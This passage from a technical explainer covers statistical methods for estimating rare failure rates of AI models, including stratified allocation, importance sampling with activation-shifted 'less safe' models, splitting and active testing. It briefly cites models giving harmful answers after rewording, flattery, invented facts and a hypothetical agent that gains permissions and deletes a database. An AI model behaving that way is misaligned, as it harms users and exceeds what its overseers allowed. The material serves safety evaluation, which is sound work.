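Proportional allocation never does worse than random testing, but the gain can be tiny. In the two-region example with all failures in B, proportional testing succeeds 9.521% of the time and random testing 9.517%. Ntafos raised this objection in 1998, arguing that proportional allocation makes a strong method behave like a weak one. In his simulations, the two methods had nearly the same chance of finding a failure. Chen, Tse and Yu replied that both chances were already close to 100%, which left little room for a difference. Their reply is fair for those simulations, but the gap is just as small in the example above, where both chances are under 10%.

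Testing by region guarantees at least one test in every region, so the chance of finding a failure is at least as high as the worst region's failure rate. Suppose there are 100 equally used regions, and one of them always fails. One test per region is certain to find it, while 100 random tests have a 63% chance. Real programs seem to be less extreme. Chen, Tse and Yu cite an experiment on programs with deliberately inserted errors, which used as many equal regions as tests. This improved on random testing by about 7.5% on average and by 27% at best.

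### What makes a region useful

Proportional and random testing are equally likely to find a failure when all regions have the same failure rate, so a division helps find failures only if it concentrates failing inputs in some regions. Suppose a chat model gives harmful answers only in one language, which accounts for 2% of requests, and does so for 1 in 200 requests in that language. If testers divide the input space into ten topics and the language is equally common in each, every topic has a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. However they allocate 1,000 tests among the topics, they have a 9.5% chance of finding a failure, the same as with random testing. If they instead divide by language and run half the tests in the rare one, the chance is 92%.

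Policy categories, such as weapons or self-harm, have this weakness. They sort requests by potential harm, but whether a model fails may depend more on the wording, the language or the length of the conversation. Angell and colleagues found that just rewording one request made Phi-4 far more likely to give a harmful answer, though all the phrasings belonged to the same policy category and topic. The phrasings would probably also land in the same embedding cluster, a group of texts that a language model represents with similar lists of numbers, usually because they have similar meanings.

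Policy categories also let a developer report results for each rule, and any division prevents testers from forgetting a region entirely. But a long list of covered topics is weak evidence of a low failure rate. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test in each of 100 regions gives high confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 25, roughly what passing 100 random tests would give.

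Regions can be useful even when they contain both passing and failing inputs. If the inputs in each region either all passed or all failed, one passing test per region would prove the system correct. But Hamlet and Taylor point out that drawing such regions requires knowing where the failures are, which is what the tests are meant to find. When they let the failure rates of the bad regions range from 20% to 100% instead of 90% to 100%, testing by region lost at most 22% of its effectiveness. A few regions with failure rates far above average are more valuable than many neatly drawn ones with ordinary rates.

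They therefore propose "suspicion testing", which bases regions on reasons to expect trouble. For ordinary software, they suggest extra tests of code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that changed late in the project, or that makes its designer uneasy. The closest equivalents for a language model might be prompts like those that broke its predecessor, or tasks that the developer added late in training. Testers can check their suspicions with a small pilot. If failure rates differ between regions by no more than chance would explain, the testers have no reason from the pilot to favour any region. They may need to redraw the boundaries or, as in counterexample-guided refinement, split regions as failures appear.

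### The best allocation for measuring a rate

A tester who wants to estimate the overall failure rate needs a different rule. The estimate is the sum of the measured failure rates in all regions, each multiplied by its share of use. Its variance is

Σ wᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ, where σᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)).

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result in region i. One more test in that region lowers the variance by about wᵢ²σᵢ² / nᵢ². If this reduction were larger in one region than in another, the tester could improve the estimate by moving a test there. At the best allocation it must therefore be equal everywhere, which means that nᵢ is proportional to wᵢσᵢ:

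nᵢ = n · wᵢσᵢ / Σ wⱼσⱼ.

This is *Neyman allocation*. For rare failures, 1 − pᵢ is close to 1 and σᵢ is close to √pᵢ, so each region gets tests in proportion to wᵢ√pᵢ. If two regions have the same share of use and the model fails 100 times as often in one of them, that region gets ten times as many tests.

Suppose region A still has 90% of use but fails 1 time in 10,000, while B has 10% of use and fails 1 time in 100. Then wᵢ√pᵢ is 0.009 for A and 0.010 for B, so Neyman allocation assigns 474 of 1,000 tests to A and 526 to B. The variance is a third of the variance under proportional allocation, so a third as many tests would give the same precision.

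If the goal is to find a single failure, the best plan is to put every test in the region with the highest failure rate, however little use that region gets. Each test in region i multiplies the chance of having missed every failure by 1 − pᵢ, regardless of how many tests the region has already had, so there are no diminishing returns. With 100 tests in this example, putting them all in B finds a failure 63% of the time, compared with 42% for Neyman allocation and 10% for random testing. A team that wants several distinct failures should spread its tests across more regions.

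Neyman allocation requires the tester to know the failure rates before measuring them. Testers usually estimate the rates with a pilot, but pilots can mislead when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the bank's testers saw no failures in 300 routine account questions. If they took the failure rate to be zero, σᵢ would also be zero, and the formula would assign no further tests to a region with 99.49% of use.

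A simple safeguard is to add one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to every region's count. Of the next 1,000 tests, routine questions would then get 958, requests to move money 41, and the untried languages 1. Proportional allocation would give requests to move money only 5. For language models, a surrogate can also help supply the missing standard deviations.

### Spreading tests apart

Proportional allocation over many small regions has the side effect of spreading tests evenly. *Adaptive random testing* pursues the same effect without regions, using a measure of distance between inputs. The basic version works as follows:

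1. Run one random input.
2. Draw a fixed number of random candidates.
3. For each candidate, find the distance to the nearest input that has already run and passed.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, discard the others, and return to step 2.

For example, suppose a program takes a number from 0 to 100 and has passed tests at 20 and 70. If the candidates are 30, 48 and 95, their distances to the nearest earlier test are 10, 22 and 25, so the tester runs 95, the farthest.

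The method assumes that failing inputs cluster. If they do, inputs near a passing input will probably pass too, so it is better to test a distant one next. *A Taxonomic Review of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Ackah-Arthur and colleagues, 2019) lists several studies that found such clusters in numerical programs, and uses short pieces of code to show how they arise. A wrong formula that applies only when two inputs are both between 0 and 10 produces a block of failures, and a threshold set slightly too low produces a strip. But if the program fails only when both inputs are divisible by 4, the failures are isolated points throughout the input space, and spreading out the tests doesn't help.

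Early results were consistent with this. Chen, Tse and Yu describe a trial on 12 programs in which adaptive random testing needed far fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure in nine of them, reducing the number by up to half. The other three programs had isolated failures, and the improvement on them was not statistically significant.

Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive random testing*, argued that such results were an illusion. They wrote that earlier studies had used either simulations or programs with unreasonably high failure rates, and had counted tests while ignoring the time needed to choose them. They ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 programs with artificial faults. On a standard example, a program that classifies triangles, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long. Even when the number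 of tests was small and fixed, and the time needed to choose them was ignored, adaptive random testing was only slightly better than random testing.

Most of the computation goes into calculating distances. With ten candidates per step, choosing 1,000 tests takes about 5 million comparisons, and choosing a million takes about 5 trillion. The method therefore needs the most computation when failures are rare, because finding them takes many tests.

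In *Testing insights*, Meyer (2011) replied on behalf of a group whose version of the method Arcuri and Briand had criticised. That version usually needed fewer tests to find a fault but took 1.6 times as long on average. Meyer noted that the group had reported this in its paper, and he conceded that total time matters more than the number of tests. But he objected to evidence from artificial faults, because they tend to resemble typing errors, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and may not be a good guide to real mistakes in a programmer's reasoning.

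This objection applies at least as much to the evidence for the method. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 55 studies that used artificial faults and only 12 that found real ones. Very few experiments with real programs involved failure rates below one in a million. The survey recommends the method only when choosing a test takes much less time than setting it up and running it.

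Language models usually meet that condition, because a model call is slow and judging the output may be even slower. Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, tried the method on 46 prompt templates, which are fixed instructions with blanks for the user's input. Choosing 500 of 1,000 inputs took 67 seconds with their slowest distance measure. Comparison time would become a problem again in a very large search, though. If it grows with the square of the number of tests, choosing a million at that speed would take more than eight years.

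The gains were small on average and depended on the distance measure. Yoon and colleagues scored each ordering of the inputs by how early the failures appeared, on a scale where a random order gets about 50 out of 100. A measure that treats two texts as close if they compress well together raised the average score by about 7%, or between three and four points. A measure based on sentence embeddings did not produce a statistically significant improvement. On a task about following directions, the compression measure scored 83, compared with 48 for a random order. On a task about the order of adjectives, the compression measure scored 65 and a random order 49, but the embedding measure scored only 37, so a poorly chosen distance measure can do worse than random ordering.

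They also tried measuring distance only from inputs that had passed, so that the neighbours of a failure remained eligible. Scores for the compression measure improved on 32 of the 46 tasks, though only by about 1% on average. The failures in all these experiments were wrong answers to benchmark questions, which are much more common than the rare harmful outputs a safety team looks for.

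## How can testing be tilted toward failures and still measure their rate?

Neyman allocation puts extra tests in regions where failures are common. The estimate stays correct because the tester weights each region's failure rate by the region's share of use. *Importance sampling* applies the same kind of correction to single inputs or outputs. The tester samples from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then weights each failure by its original probability divided by its altered one.

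### Reweighting

Take one fixed prompt with an unknown failure probability p. The target model gives answer y with probability P(y), and h(y) is 1 if the judge labels y a failure and 0 if not. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a *proposal distribution* Q that produces failing answers more often than the target does.
2. Draw n answers from Q and judge each one.
3. Give each answer the weight w(y) = P(y)/Q(y).
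4. Add up the weights of the failing answers and divide by n.

If Q makes a failing answer 50 times as likely as before, that answer counts as one fiftieth of a failure. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is correct on average over many repetitions, because Q cancels:

Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · h(y) = Σ P(y) · h(y) = p.

The cancellation works only if Q gives nonzero probability to every failing answer the target could give. Any failure that Q can't produce is missing from the sum, however many samples are drawn.

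The ideal proposal, Q(y) = P(y)h(y)/p, produces only failures, in the same proportions as the target. Every weight then equals p, so one sample gives the exact answer. Building this proposal requires already knowing p, but a tester can try to approach it by raising the probability of every failing answer by the same factor.

Suppose a failure has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the proposal makes every failing answer 1,000 times as likely, so that 10% of samples fail. To correct for this, each failure gets a weight of 0.001. If about 50 of 500 samples fail, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The only error is chance variation in the number of failures, which has a relative size of √(0.9 / (0.1 × 500)), or 13%. Plain sampling needs about 555,000 samples for the same precision, 1,100 times as many.

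Real proposals do not raise all failures equally. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the squared relative error into two parts:

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + D/r],

where r is the share of the proposal's samples that fail and D measures how unevenly the proposal treats different failures. In the example above, D is zero.

Suppose that half of the failure probability belongs to failures of kind A and half to kind B, perhaps because the model fails in two languages. The proposal produces an A failure in 10% of samples but a B failure in only 1 in 10,000. Each A failure has a weight of 0.0005 and each B failure a weight of 0.5. With 500 samples, there is a 95% chance that no B failure appears, and the estimate is then about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. If one B failure does appear, it adds 0.5/500 to the estimate, making it about ten times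 too high. Plain sampling matches this poor precision with about 2,000 samples, so the proposal now reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of only 4, down from 1,100, even though 10% of its samples still fail.

In 95% of repetitions, the tester would see about 50 failures with identical weights, so the estimate would look very reliable. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw² over the observed failures, which falls when a few weights dominate. Here it would equal the number of observed failures, its maximum value. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this diagnostic, which they also use, can stay high however badly the proposal neglects failures that have not yet appeared.

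Uneven weights are hard to avoid with text. A model generates one token at a time, so the weight of an answer is the product of the target-to-proposal probability ratios for all its tokens. If the target is 10% more likely than the proposal to choose each token of a 200-token answer, the weight is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million.

### Learning from weaker agents

In finance and manufacturing, analysts can often derive a good proposal from the mathematics of the system. No such formula exists for a trained neural network, so Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, learned a proposal from data. They tested agents that drove a simulated car or kept a simulated humanoid standing, and tilted the starting conditions x, like the shape of the track or the position of the joints.

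Uesato and colleagues needed a predictor f(x), the probability that the agent fails when it starts from x. After 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent failed once in 110,000 episodes, so learning the predictor from its own failures would have taken longer than training the agent. They instead trained f on existing records of earlier versions of the agent, which failed far more often.

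The best proposal is not simply proportional to f(x). The agent's behaviour is partly random, so the same start can end in success or failure. If u(x) is the real frequency of x and v(x) its frequency under the proposal, the variance depends on

Σ u(x)² f(x) / v(x).

Minimising this subject to the v(x) summing to 1 gives v(x) proportional to u(x)√f(x). The same square root appears in Neyman allocation for rare failures, which uses regions instead of single inputs.

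The rule is easy to apply even if nobody can write down u(x). The tester draws a start from the real distribution, runs it with probability √f(x), and otherwise discards it. A start with a predicted failure rate of 1% has a 10% chance of running, and one with a predicted rate of 0.01% has a 1% chance. If the average chance over all starts is 2%, a failure from the first counts as 0.02/0.10, or 0.2 failures, and a failure from the second counts as 0.02/0.01, or 2 failures. Drawing and discarding starts takes little time compared with running the agent, so the tester can draw many starts for each one they run.

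To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew a batch of starting conditions and ran the one with the highest predicted failure probability, f. The median driving agent failed after five episodes, compared with 1,000 under random testing. The median humanoid failed after 33, compared with 110,000. The median speed-ups were 198-fold for driving and 3,100-fold for humanoids. Replaying starting conditions that had led to failures in training took about 10,000 episodes for the median humanoid, so the predictor had learned something that carried over to new starting conditions. These speed-ups are for finding a failure, not for estimating the failure rate. For estimation, the paper claims that the method made a reliable humanoid estimate practical, when it had previously required more resources than training.

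The predictor still works if all its failure rates are wrong by the same factor, because the ranking of starts and their relative weights stay the same. But it relies on weak and strong agents failing from the same starts. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, f will be low where the new failure occurs, so the tester will rarely run those starts, and the few failures that do turn up will have huge weights.

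### Refitting the proposal in rounds

A tester without records of weaker agents can improve the proposal as results come in. The *cross-entropy method* starts with a family of proposals described by a few parameters, such as bell curves with different means. In each round, the tester samples from the current proposal, keeps the results closest to failure, and refits the proposal to them. The refit uses importance weights so that the new proposal imitates the failures the real distribution would produce, rather than those the current proposal samples most often.

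For example, suppose a simulated car crashes if the car ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s², and real braking follows a bell curve with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The probability of a crash is about 3 in 100,000. In the first round, the hardest 10% of braking events average about 3.8, so the tester moves the proposal's mean to that value. The second round moves it to about 5.3. In the third, more than 10% of samples are crashes, so the tester fits the proposal to the crashes, which moves its mean to about 6.2. About 59% of samples now crash, and the final estimate needs about 1/7,000 as many samples as plain sampling.

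Real traffic has many more dimensions, and a car can crash in several ways. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) used the cross-entropy method to test a complete driving system in simulated highway traffic. They evaluated the system 2 to 20 times as fast as with plain sampling.

The rounds need a graded score, here the strength of the braking, to tell a near miss from an ordinary drive. With a yes-or-no judge, refitting cannot start until some failures have appeared.

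### Sampling from a shifted language model

Angell and colleagues' estimator for language models keeps the prompt fixed and tilts the distribution of answers. Its proposal is a less safe version of the target model, which they make without further training by shifting the target's internal activations towards the behaviour under test. They sample answers from this version, compute each answer's probability under both versions, and use the two probabilities to reweight the answers.

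A strong shift produces more failures but also more uneven weights. Two adjustments limit the weights by keeping the shifted model close to the target. One blends the two models' next-token probabilities. The other switches to the target after the opening tokens, so every later token has a ratio of exactly 1. An early switch can still produce failures because the first few words often determine whether a model refuses or complies. If the blend takes half of each probability from the target, no token's ratio can exceed 2, so switching after ten tokens caps the weight of the whole answer at 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

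Angell and colleagues chose the strength of the shift, the blend and the handover point by running a version of the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the 313 harmful requests described earlier, then used the same settings for all requests. With 1,000 samples per request, their estimates generally agreed with counts from 10,000 plain samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough for a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate and sample size, the ideal proposal in the worked example would have matched 1,100 times as many plain samples.

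The method also measured flattery and invented facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each behaviour. It was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger when the behaviour was rarer.

The reference counts are unreliable for the rarest failures. A set of 10,000 plain samples often contains none of them, and the comparison excludes requests where this happened, so the remaining references are too high on average. Many estimates are also far below what 10,000 samples could confirm. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion.

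For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was exactly zero, while one rewording had an estimated failure rate of 14%. The zero means only that the shifted model produced no failures. The rule of three can't convert it into an upper limit on p, because the real failures may be ones that the shifted model rarely produces. A limit requires a cap on the weights. Suppose each sample has a one-in-ten chance of coming from the unaltered target. No weight can then exceed 10, but 500 clean samples show only that p is below 10 × 3/500, or 6%. Fifty clean samples from the target alone would give the same limit, so tilting reduces the number of samples needed to measure a rate but doesn't make a clean result stronger evidence.

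The method requires access to the model's weights. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that do not reason before answering. Their formula for conversations multiplies the ratios from every turn, but it needs a simulated user, and multiplying more ratios makes uneven weights more likely. Every mistake by the judge also carries over into the estimate, and a false alarm on one highly weighted answer can outweigh all the true failures.

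### Estimates against known rates

A fair test needs failures whose true rate is known. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million short answers to each of 20 ordinary prompts from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B. They looked for seven patterns that a simple text search can detect, such as profanity, Chinese characters or the word "goblin". They then compared ways of building a proposal on 21 tasks built from these patterns, with rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10.

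No method was accurate while using little compute. How well shifting the activations worked depended heavily on the pattern. On a wider set of 108 prompt-pattern pairs, it always made profanity and Chinese characters appear in at least 10% of answers but never did so for goblins or mentions of ChatGPT, whatever their original rate. Refusal may be unusually easy to shift, which would help explain why Angell and colleagues had better results.

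One method used a language model to write system prompts that encourage the pattern, then kept the best ones. This took little compute, but the resulting rate estimates, each based on 960 samples, were typically wrong by a factor of 20 to 90. Using more compute for the search hardly helped.

Fine-tuning the model on its own rare answers gave the best estimates, which were off by a factor of about four, or a little over three after blending with the original model. But this took about 4 million model runs, of which about 3 million were plain samples used to collect the training examples. For a pattern with a rate of 1 in 100,000, those 3 million samples contain about 30 examples, and counting them gives the rate to within about 18%. Counting is therefore a more accurate way to measure the rate than using the fine-tuned model, which is more useful for producing a steady supply of new examples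 to study.

In theory, a proposal needs about eᴷ/r samples, where r is again the share of its samples that fail and K measures how badly its failures cover the target's. K is the average of log(p/q) over the target's failures, where p is a failure's share of the target's failures and q is its share of the proposal's. With r at 10%, a proposal with K = 3 needs about 200 samples, and one with K = 10 needs about 220,000. In the benchmark, 28% of the proposals that produced the pattern often enough needed fewer than the 960 samples they got, and the median estimate from that 28% was 7% too low. Most of the others gave underestimates, which were larger when the proposal was further short of the samples it needed.

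That is the dangerous direction for a safety test. Computing K requires examples of the target's own failures, which the tester lacks.

The same weaknesses appeared with larger models and longer answers. In answers of up to 2,048 tokens, all the methods did worse on two behaviours that need a language model as judge, one of which was a chatbot falsely claiming to have a body. This was partly because K adds up over the tokens of an answer.

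Yang and colleagues report much larger efficiency gains on far rarer events. They train a copy of the model, rewarding it for moving towards the event and penalising it for drifting away from the original. The strength of the penalty adjusts automatically during training, depending on how even the observed weights are. Most of their events are the appearance of one chosen token in a short text. For events with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. After training, 95% of the estimates on GPT-2 Small, each using 128 samples, were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

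They chose such simple events because the true rate is easy to compute. At each step of an ordinary run, the model assigns a probability to the target token. Adding up those probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the event's rate, even if the token never appears. Checking a rate of 1 in a billion to within 10% by counting would take about 100 billion runs.

The simplicity also helps the method because the training signal could be the probability of the token that defined the event. Nobody has such a direct signal for an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database. Yang and colleagues suggest rewarding a necessary step, in this case issuing the delete command. They argue that the signal should be too broad rather than too narrow. Favouring some harmless runs wastes samples, but overlooking one kind of failure under-represents it in the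 proposal and usually makes the estimate too low. In preliminary experiments, the method tolerated signals that were too broad, though its error grew with the mismatch.

### Copying promising runs

*Splitting* methods leave the target's behaviour alone and spend more samples on runs that are getting close to failure. They suit failures that build up through milder stages. With a score s that rises towards a failure threshold, and intermediate levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to that threshold, the failure probability is

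P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₃ given s ≥ L₂) × …

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 can be split into five steps of 1 in 10. The tester runs 1,000 samples, keeps the 100 with the highest scores, makes variations on those until there are 1,000 again, and repeats. If the variations behaved like independent samples, five rounds would measure the rate to within about 21% using 5,000 runs, compared with over 2 million runs for plain sampling. In practice, variations on the same sample resemble one another, so the reduction in runs is smaller.

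*SCARCE* (2026) says this kind of method needs about 100,000 samples when the failure rate is near 1 in 100,000, compared with 10 million for plain sampling. It also notes that the errors of successive steps depend on one another, because testers usually set each level from the same samples they use to estimate the step. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* applies the approach to models whose internals the tester cannot see, and collects sample prompts and responses at each level of severity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies it to a model's activations.

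Searching for failures by repeatedly altering existing texts can fail when the failures form isolated groups, because small changes to a text rarely lead from one group to another. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to explore unusual texts, such as ones with extreme readability scores. When Yang and colleagues tried it on their token events, they found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

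With generated text, a tester can instead split partial answers. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models*, introduced learned "twist" functions for a method called twisted sequential Monte Carlo. An ideal twist is the probability that a partial answer will end in failure. The method uses the twist to favour tokens that lead towards failure, and periodically drops unpromising partial answers and copies promising ones. Weights correct for both steps. If the judge gives only yes-or-no labels, learning the twist requires examples of failure. An August 2026 extension, *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, trains the twist in stages, first on answers with mildly high scores and then on higher ones. This requires a graded score, so Xun and colleagues, who gave every method only yes-or-no labels, left it out of their comparison.

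In October 2026, the same group, with one more member, published a method that trains nothing. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, adapted a technique from the simulation of molecules:

1. Start N answers, each with a weight of 1/N.
2. Let the target model extend all of them by a few tokens.
3. Group together partial answers that seem to have similar prospects of failing.
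4. Give every group about the same number of places. Fill them by copying members of the group at random, in proportion to their weights, and divide the group's total weight equally among the copies.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the answers are nearly complete, let the model finish them, and add up the weights of those that fail.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look promising and together have a weight of 0.01. The method turns them into 500 copies with a weight of 0.00002 each, and reduces the other 990 to 500 with a weight of 0.00198 each. If 50 of the promising copies go on to fail, they add 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%, to the estimated failure rate. Every token comes from the unaltered target and each group keeps its total weight, so the estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, though bad groups make it less precise.

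They can make it much less precise. Liu and colleagues tested a small story-writing model on a prompt that leads to a toxic story about once in 80,000 runs, using 14,336 samples per estimate. The table compares the variance of each method's estimates with that of estimates from the same number of plain samples. The figures for the last two methods follow from the spreads Liu and colleagues report, and leave out the work of building a proposal.

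| Method | Share of samples that fail | Equivalent number of plain samples, per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Ensemble, groups from internal representations, then from the toxicity score | 77% | 2.16 |
| Weighted Ensemble, groups from the toxicity score only | 97% | 0.38 |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 0.1% | 0.18 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 45% | 0.47 |
| Angell and colleagues' estimator | 45% | 0.63 |

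The best of several versions that Liu and colleagues tried is only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. The others in the table are less efficient than plain sampling, even though all but the random grouping produce many failures. Each sample from an ideal proposal that failed 45% of the time would be equivalent to about 66,000 plain samples. These methods are still valuable for discovering failures. Plain sampling would find no toxic story in 84% of runs of this size, while the estimator of Angell and colleagues found none in about 11%.

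The toxicity score is misleading because it measures how toxic a story is so far, not how toxic it will become. After a few words, nearly all stories score the same, so the method has no basis for choosing which ones to copy. Later, it makes many copies of the few that have already turned toxic. Nearly all the final stories then fail, but many of them probably descend from the same few openings, so they provide far less information than the same number of independent stories would. Grouping stories by the model's internal representations in the early stages, and by the score only afterwards, reduced the problem.

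Even the good results are imprecise. The best version's estimates varied from run to run by more than the rate itself, so the average of 40 runs still has a standard error of about 25%. The reference rate comes from about a million plain samples, which contained roughly 13 toxic stories. Differences of a few percentage points between methods on this prompt are therefore not meaningful.

Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For a request with a failure rate of 0.25%, Weighted Ensemble's estimates varied less than half as much as plain sampling's would. At rates of 2.6% and 3.8% they varied slightly more, so there was no reason to use the method. The estimator of Angell and colleagues did worse on all three requests. But on two of them, the supposedly unsafe version of the model it sampled from (the proposal) failed less often than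 the target, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a well-tuned proposal would have done.

Weighted Ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the tests. Liu and colleagues set up each method for stories above a high toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused the same samples, which raised the true rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. Both proposal-based estimates were about 60% too low because their proposals rarely produced the milder stories that now counted. The Weighted Ensemble estimates that used internal representations stayed within about 2% of the true rate. A developer who tightens a policy after testing therefore only needs to relabel the saved Weighted Ensemble answers, but may need to replace a proposal built for the old policy and sample again.

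## Can a predictive model choose which prompts to test?

Importance sampling needs a proposal distribution, and a good one is hard to build for text. Choosing what to test is easier when the tester already has a list of prompts or conversations to pick from. Suppose a developer has logs of 10,000 conversations and can pay experts to review 400 of them. A surrogate, which predicts how the target model did on each conversation, can help choose the 400.

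*Active testing* chooses items at random but favours those with a high predicted *loss*, a measure of how bad an output is. With pass-or-fail labels, the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The method then weights the results to correct the bias from this uneven sampling. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) developed the method's current form for settings where the target's outputs are easy to obtain but correct labels need an expert.

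### Drawing items by predicted loss

With N items in the pool and a budget of M labels, the method works as follows:

1. The surrogate predicts the loss on every unlabelled item.
2. The tester draws one item at random, with a higher probability q for items with a higher predicted loss.
3. An expert labels it, which reveals the true loss.
4. The tester retrains the surrogate on the new label, if that is affordable, and returns to step 1.
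5. After M labels, the tester multiplies each loss by a weight and takes the average.

The weight of the m-th item is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) · [1/((N − m + 1) · q) − 1].

This formula comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021), by Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth. At step m, N − m + 1 items remain, so (N − m + 1) · q is the item's chance of being drawn divided by its chance in an even draw. If the draw was even, the weight is 1. The factor in front shrinks the correction as the budget approaches the size of the pool, because labeling the whole pool leaves no bias to correct.

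Kossen and colleagues draw items in proportion to predicted loss. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the root mean square of the predicted loss, which accounts for the surrogate's uncertainty. For pass-or-fail labels, the root mean square equals the square root of the predicted failure probability, which Uesato and colleagues also use in their rule for simulated agents.

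Suppose the pool has 1,000 conversations and the budget is 50 reviews. The surrogate predicts a 36% failure rate for 100 of the conversations and 1% for the rest. If conversations are drawn in proportion to their predicted failure rates, the first has an 80% chance of coming from the risky 100. Drawing in proportion to the square root of the predicted rate lowers that chance to 40%. Under the square-root rule, a failure on the first draw counts as 0.29 failures if it comes from the risky group and 1.48 if it comes from the others.

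The estimate is correct on average even if the surrogate is bad, as long as every item has some chance of selection. Kossen and colleagues therefore never let an item's probability fall much below a fifth of what it would be under uniform random sampling, which also limits the weights to about 5. On image classifiers, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random sampling for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the two easier datasets, and about half as many for CIFAR-100.

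A bad surrogate can still make the estimate less precise than random sampling. The shortcut of using the target's own uncertainty misses its confident mistakes, which contribute most to the loss. This shortcut did worse than random sampling for one image classifier trained on only 250 examples. The best surrogate for that classifier was a random forest, a much simpler kind of model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that it helped because its mistakes differed from the target's.

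### Choosing items to test and items to train on

Rules from the older field of *active learning*, which choose items to label for training, do not carry over well to testing. Suppose a model fails on a certain kind of prompt half the time, essentially at random. Once the trainer knows this, labeling more of these prompts adds little to training, so an active learning rule would select others. A tester still has to sample them, because their failures count towards the average failure rate and their randomness makes that rate harder to measure.

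In Kossen and colleagues' tests on Fashion-MNIST, a popular active-learning rule based only on uncertainty that more data could remove gave worse estimates than a simple rule based on total uncertainty. A biased estimate of the loss can help in training by partly cancelling another bias, the model's tendency to look too good on its own training data, but in testing it only makes the answer wrong.

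### A small surrogate for a large language model

Retraining a surrogate after every label is slow when the surrogate is a language model. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) avoided retraining by putting up to 50 labelled examples in the surrogate's prompt, a technique called in-context learning. They left the surrogate unchanged after that, so it needed to process each item in the pool only once.

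The experiments used Llama-2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters and Gemma-3 4B. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews and of financial news, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, detecting hate speech, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Across the first four tasks, with Llama models as both surrogates and targets and budgets of up to 400 labels, active testing cut the squared error by a median of 32% compared with random sampling. Squared error under random sampling is inversely proportional to the number of labels, so active testing needs roughly a third fewer labels to reach the same error. The typical error falls by only about 18%, because it is the square root of the squared error.

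The 7-billion-parameter surrogate was often good enough to test a target model ten times its size. It also worked when the tester chose items using only the surrogate's uncertainty, without first running the target on the whole pool. This could be useful for testing agents, where running the target may be the main expense.

When the 70-billion-parameter model served as surrogate for a target of the same size on film reviews, the squared error after 400 labels was 3.4 times that of random sampling. Berrada and colleagues inspected the 45 sentences with the largest losses in the pool of 10,000 and found that 75% were mislabeled. Removing the 136 sentences with the largest losses solved the problem. Presumably the surrogate and the target both assigned high probability to the right answer, so the method seldom drew these sentences. When it did draw one, it multiplied a huge loss by a weight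 of up to about 10. A real failure that the surrogate didn't predict would have the same effect.

Weak surrogates caused milder problems. On the subjectivity task, the small Llama's predictions barely correlated with the large Llama's actual losses, and active testing did no better than random sampling. Berrada and colleagues say the method "fails gracefully" when the surrogate is too weak, but in their hardest MMLU setting, its squared error after 400 labels was 30% to 40% higher than random sampling's with either Llama surrogate.

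A tester who runs active testing once cannot directly see such a failure. Berrada and colleagues propose resampling the weighted losses to estimate the error, and their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 88% of the time. But resampling only reuses losses already observed, so it cannot reveal a large loss that the draws missed. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues derive intervals with a mathematical guarantee that holds only for large samples.

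They also report that random sampling beat standard active testing on two image datasets. One was CIFAR-100, where Kossen and colleagues had halved the number of labels with a different surrogate. They instead have a second model label the entire pool and use the expert labels mainly to correct its predictions. This method beat random sampling in nearly all their experiments, none of which involved language models.

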